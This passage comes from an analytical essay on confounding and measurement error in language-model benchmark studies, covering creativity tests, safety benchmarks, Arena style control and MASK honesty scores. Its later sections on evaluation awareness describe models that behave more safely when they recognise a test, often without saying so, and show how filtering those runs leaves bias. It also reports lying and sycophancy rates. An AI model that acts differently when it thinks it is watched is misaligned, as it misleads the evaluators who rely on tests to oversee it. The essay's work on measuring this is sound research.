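| Release date | 0.48 | 68% |
| One typical benchmark | 0.79 | 34% |
| Average of eleven benchmarks | 0.98 | 5% |

A model's size is one cause of its capability, and later models tend to have better training data and methods, so size and release date are not noisy readings of capability in the way that a heat rating is a noisy reading of temperature. The formula depends only on the correlations, so it still works if size and date are related to the predictor and the outcome only through general capability. But a larger model may also know more rare words, which could directly raise its score on a creativity test that asks for unusual words. Adjusting for size would then remove some of the difference that the researcher wants to study. Zhu gives a similar warning about release dates, because the part of a score that rises with the date includes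 real progress.

### Why a repeatable score can be a poor control

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, has about 12,000 questions. If a model answers 80% of them correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is less than 0.4 percentage points. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 models with scores on both MMLU-Pro and EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark. The standard deviation of these models' MMLU-Pro scores is about 15 points. Random error therefore accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance between models, and they would rank almost identically on a second set of similar questions.

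MMLU-Pro could still have a λ of 0.79 or lower, because much of the benchmark-specific part of a model's score is the same on every run. Some models know more academic facts, or handle a particular answer format better, than others of similar general capability. Some have seen the test questions during training (contamination). Rerunning a benchmark does not average out these effects, which Kearns calls item-specific errors.

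These stable errors may also be differential. A developer that trains its models heavily on exam questions may spend less effort on their prose. If so, the models' MMLU-Pro scores would overstate their general capability by an amount related to how well they write.

### Why related models are not independent cases

Significance tests usually assume that each case provides separate information. But many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few originals, and share training data, design and often mistakes. Kearns's 4,395 models come from a leaderboard with only 64 distinct architectures.

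Suppose those models formed 64 equally large families, and family membership explained 70% of the variance in the predictor and 70% of the variance in the regression's errors. The variance of the estimated slope would then be larger than for independent models by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7

where m is the number of models in a family, here about 69. This comes to 34, so the study would be about as precise as one with 130 independent models. A researcher who ignored the families would report standard errors almost six times too small.

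Some researchers remove near-duplicate models before analysis, which can change the result. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac reduced a leaderboard of 3,862 models to 591 before fitting their factor model. Zhu's leaderboard lists the same model several times under different reasoning settings, and 96 of these configurations have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Across those configurations, adjusting for release date lowered the leading factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, just below Zhu's preset threshold of 15. With only one entry for each of the 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points. The 95% interval for the 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so neither analysis shows how much of the factor is related to release date.

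Removing duplicates does not make the remaining models independent, because two different models from one company may share most of their training methods. This dependence can make an estimate look too precise, and it can also bias the estimate. If one company's models do well on both tests being compared, the company acts as a confounder, and controlling for general capability will remove only part of its influence.

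### Creativity tests after controlling for MMLU-Pro

Schapiro and colleagues asked whether short creativity tests designed for people can predict how creative language models are in practice. They gave several such tests to 55 models and compared the results with seven benchmarks of creative work.

In the Remote Associates Test, a model gets three words and has to find a fourth that links them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". In the Divergent Association Task, the model has to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Software represents each noun as a list of numbers based on how people use the word, and the score is the average distance between these lists.

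The researchers argued that a creativity test should predict more than general capability already does, which is a claim of incremental validity. They removed from each benchmark score the part that MMLU-Pro predicts, and correlated the remainder with the test. If X is the creativity test, Y the benchmark and W the MMLU-Pro score, the result is

[r(XY) − r(XW) × r(YW)] / √(1 − r(YW)²)

The numerator is the same as for a partial correlation, so it reaches zero under the same conditions. The table gives the results for three creative-writing benchmarks. In Arena, users vote on which model's writing they prefer. In EQ-Bench, the language model Claude Sonnet compares the texts, and in Mazur, several language models grade short stories. The last column uses the published correlations to estimate the λ above which MMLU-Pro could no longer explain the whole association. This estimate is not from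 the paper.

| Test | Writing benchmark | Raw correlation | After removing MMLU-Pro | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Associates | Arena | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Remote Associates | EQ-Bench | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Remote Associates | Mazur | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Divergent Association | Arena | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Divergent Association | EQ-Bench | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
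| Divergent Association | Mazur | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

All six raw correlations were statistically significant. After the adjustment, the Divergent Association Task still significantly predicted all three benchmarks, but the Remote Associates Test no longer significantly predicted any. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the Remote Associates Test is effectively a measure of general capability.

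Measurement error in the control is unlikely to overturn that conclusion for Arena and EQ-Bench, because little correlation remains after controlling for MMLU-Pro, and under classical error a more accurate control would leave even less. The result for Mazur is less clear, because a correlation of 0.28 across fewer than 21 models is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one.

Measurement error is a greater threat to the positive finding. In the published figures for EQ-Bench, the Divergent Association Task correlates with the benchmark at 0.76 before adjustment and 0.53 after, and MMLU-Pro correlates with the benchmark at 0.77. Putting these figures into the formula gives a correlation of 0.55 between the Divergent Association Task and MMLU-Pro. The required reliability is then 0.55 × 0.77/0.76, or about 0.56.

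The raw correlation of 0.76 covers 35 models, but the adjusted one covers only those with an MMLU-Pro score, which appear to be the 26 mentioned earlier. The researchers averaged the task's scores over three ways of representing words, but published individual models' scores for only one, GloVe. With GloVe scores, the raw correlation is 0.59 for all 35 models and about 0.61 for the 26, so the difference in samples probably matters little here. The required reliability for the 26 models is about 0.70 with GloVe scores, higher than with the averaged scores because GloVe scores predict writing less well.

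The mismatch may matter more for Mazur. The required reliability of 0.02 implies that the Divergent Association Task and MMLU-Pro are almost uncorrelated among the models with Mazur scores, but they correlate at 0.55 in the EQ-Bench calculation. With so few models, a handful can change such a correlation considerably.

A λ of 0.79, the estimate for a typical benchmark on Zhu's leaderboard, would exceed the threshold of 0.56. Correcting for that much error would lower the task's standardised slope for EQ-Bench from 0.48 to about 0.37. But under the stricter formula of Sorjonen and colleagues, λ must be at least about 0.73 to show that the association is significantly stronger than residual confounding would produce. MMLU-Pro may or may not reach that level as a measure of the general capability that matters for writing.

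Another problem is that seven of the 26 models are versions of Claude, and several of these score near the top on both the Divergent Association Task and EQ-Bench. Leaving out the Claude models lowers the raw correlation for the GloVe scores from 0.61 to 0.39, and the correlation after controlling for MMLU-Pro from 0.29 to 0.20. A Claude model also judges EQ-Bench, though the benchmark's designers took steps to limit known biases of such judges. Anthropic's training methods or the judge's biases could account for part of the association.

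Even an association that survived all these checks would not show that the Divergent Association Task measures creativity. A simple program that keeps picking the word farthest from those it has already chosen averages 94.1 on the task, compared with 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model, included "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers. Scores on the task also did not predict how varied a model's answers to a repeated prompt are.

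Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions scored higher on the task, averaging 81.4 rather than 77.4, but used only about a third as many different words across 40 answers. Differences in instruction tuning might make some models better at both word lists and fiction without changing their MMLU-Pro scores much, and adjusting for those scores would then miss these differences.

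### Skill profiles and finer controls

Replacing one coarse control with several finer ones can remove more confounding, but it may also remove what a researcher is trying to measure. Both possibilities arise in *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how well 3,811 language models have mastered each of 100 skills.

The researchers used a language model to name the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, then grouped similar names. The skills include handling word-count limits and judging the truth of nested statements. A statistical model then estimated each language model's mastery of every skill from its answers to some of the questions. The researchers checked these estimates against accuracy on questions they had set aside.

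A strong model does well on most skills, so mastery of any skill predicts accuracy on that skill's questions even if the skill labels are meaningless. Arda and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations across models for the 41 skills with at least ten questions. They also ran a placebo test in which they shuffled the questions' skill labels within each benchmark.

| Control | Actual skills | Shuffled skills |
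|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

With overall accuracy as the control, most of the apparent skill-specific information was still present when skill labels were shuffled within each benchmark, which indicates residual confounding. Shuffling removes the link between a question and its skill, but each question keeps a label from its own benchmark. A model that is unusually good at IFEval, which tests following detailed instructions, will do well on any random set of IFEval questions. Overall accuracy captures this strength poorly because 5,761 of the 9,523 questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

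Controlling separately for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks removed the placebo effect and left the actual skills with a partial correlation of 0.135. Subtracting the placebo result from the actual one under the coarser control gives a similar figure, 0.13, so the skill labels probably contain a modest amount of information beyond how good a model is at each benchmark.

The drop to 0.021 is harder to interpret. The finer control may have removed the last of the confounding, which would mean that the skills add almost nothing to knowing how a model does on each subtask. But many skills overlap heavily with subtasks. If all the questions for a skill came from one subtask, a model's mastery of the skill and its accuracy on the subtask would be nearly the same quantity, calculated from the same answers. Controlling for accuracy would then leave almost no variation in mastery, even if the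 skill were real.

Arda and colleagues conclude that their estimates carry information beyond benchmark-level accuracy, but that they cannot separate this information from accuracy on subtasks. A second placebo test, with labels shuffled within subtasks, would help separate the two. If the actual labels still did better than the shuffled ones, the skills would have to reflect differences finer than those between subtasks.

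Noise in the outcome also makes the partial correlations smaller. Each skill is tested with ten questions, so measured accuracy has a standard error of about 16 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. The true partial correlations could therefore be considerably larger than 0.135 and 0.021.

### One factor or several

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure something other than general capability. Four of the twelve benchmarks are of this kind. GDPval has models carry out paid professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line work, and τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench test whether models can use tools to complete tasks for customers. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

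The analysis used the 96 configurations with all twelve scores. Zhu tested how many factors the scores contain, keeping a factor only if it accounted for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. With each benchmark's variance set to 1, the first factor had a variance of 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79, while the second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed, both before and after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date. By this test, the economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own.

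Zhu then held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors extracted from them explained 80.8%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), and reducing the data to one entry per model barely changed the result.

Measurement error in the average could explain some of this gain. Suppose only one factor exists, a hidden benchmark has reliability λ, and the average has reliability ρ. The average then explains a share λρ of the hidden benchmark's variance, while a perfect measure of the factor would explain λ. Removing all the error from the average would improve the prediction by

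λ(1 − ρ)

With an average correlation of 0.79, the Spearman-Brown formula gives ρ as about 0.976 for eleven benchmarks. Error in the average could then produce a gain of at most 0.019 if λ is 0.79, or 0.024 if λ is 1. The first figure is half the observed gain and equals the lower end of its interval. Such error is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the data do not firmly rule it out.

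Similarities between benchmarks could explain the rest of the gain. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks was still among the eleven predictors. The two customer-service benchmarks are also related. Several factors can capture this kind of similarity, whereas a plain average dilutes it. That part of the gain would then reflect what two similar tests share, which might be a task format rather than an economic capability. Zhu notes that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

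Two other results weaken the case for a separate economic capability. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. Their advantage over the single average appeared only in linear regressions. Methods based on decision trees, which predicted the economic benchmarks less accurately, favoured the single average.

However, the factor-counting test is weak evidence against a second capability. The eleven components after the first have a total variance of only 2.47, so the second would have to account for almost two thirds of that to pass the threshold of 1.57. With 96 configurations, the test could miss a smaller economic factor.

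Other studies have found different numbers of factors. Kearns describes an analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three in 29 models, though the fit fell below the usual standards, perhaps because the sample was small. Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit with separate factors modelled on human abilities, so they settled on a general factor and another for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Zhu cites a study that found eight factors in 60 models, using less strict rules for keeping factors. The number depends on the rule for keeping factors, the benchmarks and the models, so it cannot by itself show how many capabilities language models have.

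### Modelling size and error together

Kearns proposes a statistical model, the structured capabilities model, that includes both language model size and measurement error. He argues that existing approaches each leave out one of them. Ordinary factor models ignore size, so their leading factor may largely reflect it. Observational scaling laws, a method for predicting the performance of language models, summarise benchmark scores by their principal components. This treats all the variation in the scores as capability, including errors specific to one benchmark.

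The structured capabilities model has two parts:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = L × capability + error

The coefficient w is how much a capability grows with the parameter count, and the remainder is the part of the capability that size does not predict. L is the benchmark's loading, and the error contains anything specific to that benchmark. With several capabilities, w becomes a vector and L becomes a matrix.

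Scores do not rise in a straight line with size, because a weak model still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing and no model can score above 100%. Kearns therefore transforms each score before fitting the model. If c is the share a model would get right by guessing, the main step is

transformed score = log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

For questions with four options, the guessing rate c is 0.25. A score of 0.70 becomes log(0.45/0.30), or 0.41, and a score of 0.90 becomes log(0.65/0.10), or 1.87. The transformed values can have a linear relationship with log(size). A score at or below the guessing rate has no finite transformed value, so the method works poorly for models that cannot do a task at all.

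The data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models until March 2025. Kearns used 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm, and kept the 4,395 models with complete results. He reports that his statistical model fits better than an ordinary factor model on indices that penalise complexity, and that it removes a dominant factor that seemed to represent model size. He also reports that its capability estimates predict benchmarks not used to fit the model more accurately than estimates from observational scaling laws.

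Models still differ in general capability after controlling for size. The 19 subtasks still had an average correlation of 0.48, so a single component must account for at least half of their variance, compared with at least 66% before. Something besides size makes models good at many tasks at once, and the quality and amount of their training data are obvious candidates.

The factor model's error term is useful to researchers who want to control for general capability. Someone testing a creativity measure could enter several benchmarks as indicators of general capability and let the factor model estimate how well each reflects it, instead of treating MMLU-Pro as a perfect measure. Like other factor models, this one requires the benchmarks' errors to be independent, and they won't be if developers prepare their AI systems for all the popular benchmarks together.

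The evidence for the model is also limited to one family of multiple-choice tasks and to open language models whose size is known. Many of these language models are closely related, which makes the fit look more certain than it is. Kearns says the model does not support causal conclusions, even though it places size before capability.

### Fine-tuning every model on the same task

Another approach is to change the models so that they no longer differ in the confounder. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), where the confounder is how much a model has been trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. Such training is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it can make one model look more capable than another that has merely had less of it.

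Outsiders can't measure this practice well because developers rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant examples before testing it. They applied this method to MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Models released after November 2023 had scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, but they no longer had a clear advantage after the fine-tuning.

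A regression that adjusted for release date or a rough indicator of practice would have removed only part of the effect of differences in practice between models. Fine-tuning reduces the differences themselves, so the researcher does not need to measure them. The method can still fall short if some models need more fine-tuning than they receive. If practice puts newer models 10 points ahead and fine-tuning closes 90% of the gap, they will still appear 1 point better.

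Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). After fine-tuning, the models' rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks, and one factor could describe nearly all the scores. Some of the extra factors in ordinary leaderboard data may therefore reflect unequal practice rather than separate capabilities. This could also apply to Zhu's results, but nobody has tested it by fine-tuning those models on the economic benchmarks.

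The method requires suitable training examples and permission to fine-tune the model, which companies often restrict for their most advanced systems. It also measures what a model can do after fine-tuning, while a buyer may care more about how it performs as sold. The method does not equalise general capability across models, so researchers still need to control for it to show that a test measures something else.

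Fine-tuning models on some tests would make their scores uninformative. Models trained on the Divergent Association Task could probably learn to choose words much as the simple program does. They would then all score close to its average of 94.1, and the small remaining differences would be unlikely to predict which model writes better fiction.

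## Tests as proxies for AI dispositions

A disposition, such as honesty, harmlessness or willingness to cheat, is a tendency to behave in a certain way. To measure one, researchers put an AI model in situations where it could behave well or badly and count how often it behaves badly. This count is only a proxy for the disposition, because it also depends on how capable the model is, how it writes, and whether it recognises that it is in a test. All three can confound comparisons between models, and researchers can measure them only roughly.

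### Safety benchmarks and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. They then used the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, as each model's capabilities score. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer behaviour.

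| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by a language model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 0.62 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite manipulation | −0.28 to −0.43 |
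| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A typical capability benchmark has a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708) with the capabilities score. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with that score almost as strongly, so a developer could raise scores on both just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues estimate that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied have this problem.

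Safety training is unlikely to be the main reason TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with capability. Companies that build the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which could produce such a correlation. But the scores still correlated at 0.70 with capability among base models, which have not had instruction tuning.

The low correlations are less certain because 26 models is a small sample. Discrim-Eval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as awarding scholarships, had a correlation of 0.33 with capability (95% interval about −0.06 to 0.64).

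How researchers score a test also affects how much capability it captures. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while root mean squared calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, and root mean squared calibration error leaves out the second term.

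### Adjusting a safety score for capability

An analyst can adjust a test's scores for capability instead of redesigning the test. Suppose a developer's new models are exactly as honest as its old ones but one standard deviation more capable. Scores on an honesty test rise by 0.6 for each standard deviation of capability, so the new models score 0.6 higher.

The analyst adjusts for a capability index with a reliability of 0.8 within each group. By the two-group formula, the adjustment reduces the gap by 0.48, leaving 0.12. The new models still look more honest, and the analyst may report that the gain is "not explained by capability".

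One study would rarely detect a gap of 0.12. If honesty scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, a study would need 450 independent models per group for the gap to reach significance about half the time. But the bias favours the more capable models in every such comparison, so someone who averaged many studies could conclude that honesty was steadily improving. For a disposition that gets worse with capability, such as sycophancy, the same error would make new models look worse than they are.

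An index built from many benchmarks can remove more of the confounding. The twelve benchmarks in *Safetywashing* had an average pairwise correlation of 0.675, which gives their mean score a reliability of about 0.96 and lowers the spurious gain to about 0.02. But λ could be much lower if the honesty test also depends on an ability the benchmarks don't measure, such as keeping track of a long scenario.

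In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) adjusted the scores of up to 22 models for capability on several tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They measured capability with an index that combined MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After adjustment, safety on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. The 95% interval, which allows for similarities between models from the same developer, was 0.17 to 0.97.

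Error in the index is unlikely to explain this result, because the index correlated at only 0.08 with jailbreak resistance. Even if it correlated at 0.5 with AgentHarm scores, its reliability would have to be as low as about 0.06 for error to explain the result. A better explanation is that both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the correlation as evidence that the two tests agree, not as evidence of general safety.

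Capability is a more serious confounder for success at ordinary tasks, which correlated at 0.60 with the index. After adjustment, no safety score was significantly associated with task success. But the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Wang and colleagues warn that error in their capability measures can weaken adjusted correlations, though residual confounding can also strengthen them.

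The choice of metric also matters in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' behaviour and labels them safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. On the benchmark's headline metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

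Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on capability and safety benchmarks. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more similar to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

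Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies control for general ability by removing the first principal component from every benchmark. This would be another imperfect control. If researchers calculated the component from all the benchmarks, including the safety ones, it could also reflect some of the dispositions they wanted to study.

### Length and style in preference votes

Voters in Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so a model can gain votes through its style without giving better answers. Arena tries to correct for this with style control, a regression that *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) also uses. For answers from models A and B, it has the form

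log odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄

Each β is a model's rating. The four d terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* divides the difference in length by the answers' combined length, so if one answer has 600 tokens (word fragments) and the other has 300, the result is 0.33. The γ coefficients show how much each feature affects votes. The ratings then estimate how users would vote if the answers had the same length and formatting.

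Length has the largest effect. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena published a coefficient of 0.249 for it in 2024. With that coefficient, an answer one unit longer on the regression's scale would win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026).

The adjustment changes some rankings more than others. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers models that interpret images, found that the top-rated open model, InternVL2, owed its position largely to its style. *Copilot Arena* (2025) compared coding assistants and controlled for response time and length, but the broad tiers of its ranking hardly changed, perhaps because short pieces of code leave less room for style to influence votes.

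Style also includes tone, confidence and flattery, which the four features do not measure. Suppose two models give answers of equal accuracy, length and formatting, but one flatters users, which adds 0.3 to its log odds of winning. The flattering model will get 57% of the votes. On Arena's scale, where a 400-point gap means tenfold odds, its rating will be 52 points higher both before and after style control.

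*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from a French arena, controlling for up to thirteen features of the answers, but warns that the remaining coefficient "should not be read as pure skill". Extra controls may also remove some of the substance. A thorough answer often needs more words, so controlling for length can penalise a model for being thorough.

### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is in ordinary use. Differences in awareness also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models both misbehave in 2% of runs when they are aware of a test and in 20% when they are not. If the first is aware in 20% of runs and the second in 60%, their measured rates will be 16.4% and 9.2%, and the second will look much safer.

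Researchers most often measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for statements such as "this may be a test" in its written reasoning. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran the model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they made the model mention testing unusually often. It did so in about a third of the runs.

| What the model wrote | Share of runs | Refusals |
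|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, purpose not stated | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Awareness therefore has at least two forms with very different links to refusal, and a single yes-or-no label combines them. Some of the differences arise because certain requests prompt both more refusals and more suspicion. When each request counts equally, the model refuses an average of 38.8% of the time when it doesn't mention a test and 73.6% when it mentions a safety test, so the gap falls from 45 percentage points to 35.

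Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. They used a probe, a simple formula that classifies a model's internal state, to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time. But when the models answered prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, a judge found signs that they were aware of being tested in only 0.17% to 6.1% of outputs. The correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's stayed below 0.19.

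This low correlation exaggerates the mismatch. When only 6% of outputs show signs of awareness, even a perfect probe could reach a rank correlation of at most about 0.41. The probe was also noisy, and every prompt in that comparison came from a test. Still, the figures suggest that a model can represent the difference between tests and ordinary use without writing about it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never said they were aware of being tested in scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave.

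Developers and outside evaluators have also encountered this problem in the most advanced models. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute finding that newer open models more often express awareness of being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety.

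It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on open models' answers.

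Both results can be right if awareness affects behaviour without the model stating it. Alternatively, suppressing awareness may also affect refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found evidence of this in QwQ-32B. Suppressing neurons linked to stated awareness also reduced refusals in runs that never mentioned a test, and the statements explained only a small part of the change in refusals.

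### Dropping the runs that mention a test

As a precaution, evaluators often drop every run in which the model says it is being tested. This adjusts for test awareness with a noisy proxy, because the model is sometimes aware of the test without saying so, and those runs stay in the data.

Suppose a model is aware in 60% of its runs and says so in half of those. It misbehaves in 2% of aware runs and 20% of unaware ones. Across all runs it misbehaves in

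0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

Dropping the runs that mention a test removes 30% of the data. The remaining 70% consists of 30 percentage points of silent aware runs and 40 of unaware runs, so the new estimate is

(0.3 × 2% + 0.4 × 20%) / 0.7 = 12.3%

The true rate without awareness is 20%, so 71% of the bias remains. In general, if a is the share of runs that are aware and s is the share of aware runs that say so, the surviving share of the bias is

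(1 − s) / (1 − as)

This is the residual-bias formula with s in place of λ and a in place of δ². The table shows the results when 60% of runs are aware.

| Aware runs that say so | Estimate after filtering | Bias remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 96% |
| 50% | 12.3% | 71% |
| 80% | 15.8% | 38% |
| 95% | 18.7% | 12% |

The calculation assumes that the judge never flags an unaware run, and that aware runs misbehave equally often whether or not they mention the test. If the judge also flags 10% of the unaware runs, the estimate for s = 0.5 falls to 11.8%. In the earlier comparison of two models, filtering with s = 0.5 raises one model's rate from 16.4% to 18.0% and the other's from 9.2% to 12.3%. The two models have identical tendencies, but the one that is aware more often still looks safer by almost 6 percentage points.

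*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) applied this kind of filter to 15 models when comparing cues in the user's message with cues in a tool's output. A judge flagged awareness in an average of 2.7% of runs with user cues and 0.9% with tool cues. Dropping those runs slightly widened the gap between the two kinds of cue in some models, such as Kimi K2.6, where it rose from 0.215 to 0.241. The paper concludes that flagged awareness does not explain the gap. But with so few flagged runs, the filter provides little evidence about the influence of awareness that the models did not state.

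If researchers know s, they can correct the estimate instead of just filtering. In the invented case they see that 30% of runs mention a test and that 2% of those runs misbehave. With s = 0.5, the share of aware runs must be 0.3/0.5 = 60%, and the rate among unaware runs is

(9.2% − 0.6 × 2%) / 0.4 = 20%

The result depends heavily on s. An analyst who assumes s = 0.6 gets 16.4%, and one who assumes s = 0.4 gets 30.8%.

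To estimate s, researchers need another sign of awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trains a model to produce a marker whenever it believes it is being tested, which labels awareness in each run even if the model does not mention it. This could show how often awareness goes unstated in that model, though the rate may differ in models without such training. Aranguri proposes using the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, which can reveal a tendency to mention testing that does not appear in a single run. This would reduce random variation between runs, but it may still miss awareness in models that never put it into words.

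### Paired prompts within one model

Researchers can avoid adjusting for capability by comparing a model with itself. MASK, the honesty test that Heidari and colleagues used, works this way. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,500 examples, each about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to state something false. Other prompts ask neutrally about the same fact, several times, to establish what the model believes.

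A model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its own belief, even if that belief is wrong. Accuracy is a separate score that compares the belief with the truth. A model that states its mistaken belief therefore loses points for accuracy but not for honesty.

Separating honesty from accuracy changed the results considerably. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. On TruthfulQA, which does not separate the two, larger models score higher. Published lie rates on MASK ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

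Pairing does not remove capability completely, because MASK does not count a lie when the model has no consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie on half of the facts they have beliefs about. If one has beliefs on 60% of the facts and the other on 90%, their lie rates will be 30% and 45%. The less knowledgeable model will look more honest because it has fewer opportunities to lie. This could explain part of the negative correlation with computation. Dividing the number of lies by the number of facts a model has beliefs about would remove this effect.

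Awareness can also differ between the two prompts. A request that pushes a model to lie may look more like a test than a neutral question does. If so, the difference between the model's two answers reflects awareness as well as pressure. The researchers tried to limit this by avoiding obviously fictional settings and placeholder names such as "John Doe".

### Randomised wording and style

Randomisation deals with style as it does with other confounders. Researchers could write a short, plain version and a long, formatted version of every answer, and choose at random which one users see. Style would then be unrelated to which model wrote the answer. They could also rewrite all the answers in one style, which might remove differences in tone that nobody has measured. Either way, they would have to check that rewriting had not changed the content.

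The arena studies are observational, because users saw whatever style each model produced, and their estimates are uncertain. In *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.169 in the first stage (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in the second (0.242 to 0.559). A randomised study could measure the effect of length directly by asking people to choose between a longer and a shorter version of the same answer. If people choose the longer version 56% of the time, about 500 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

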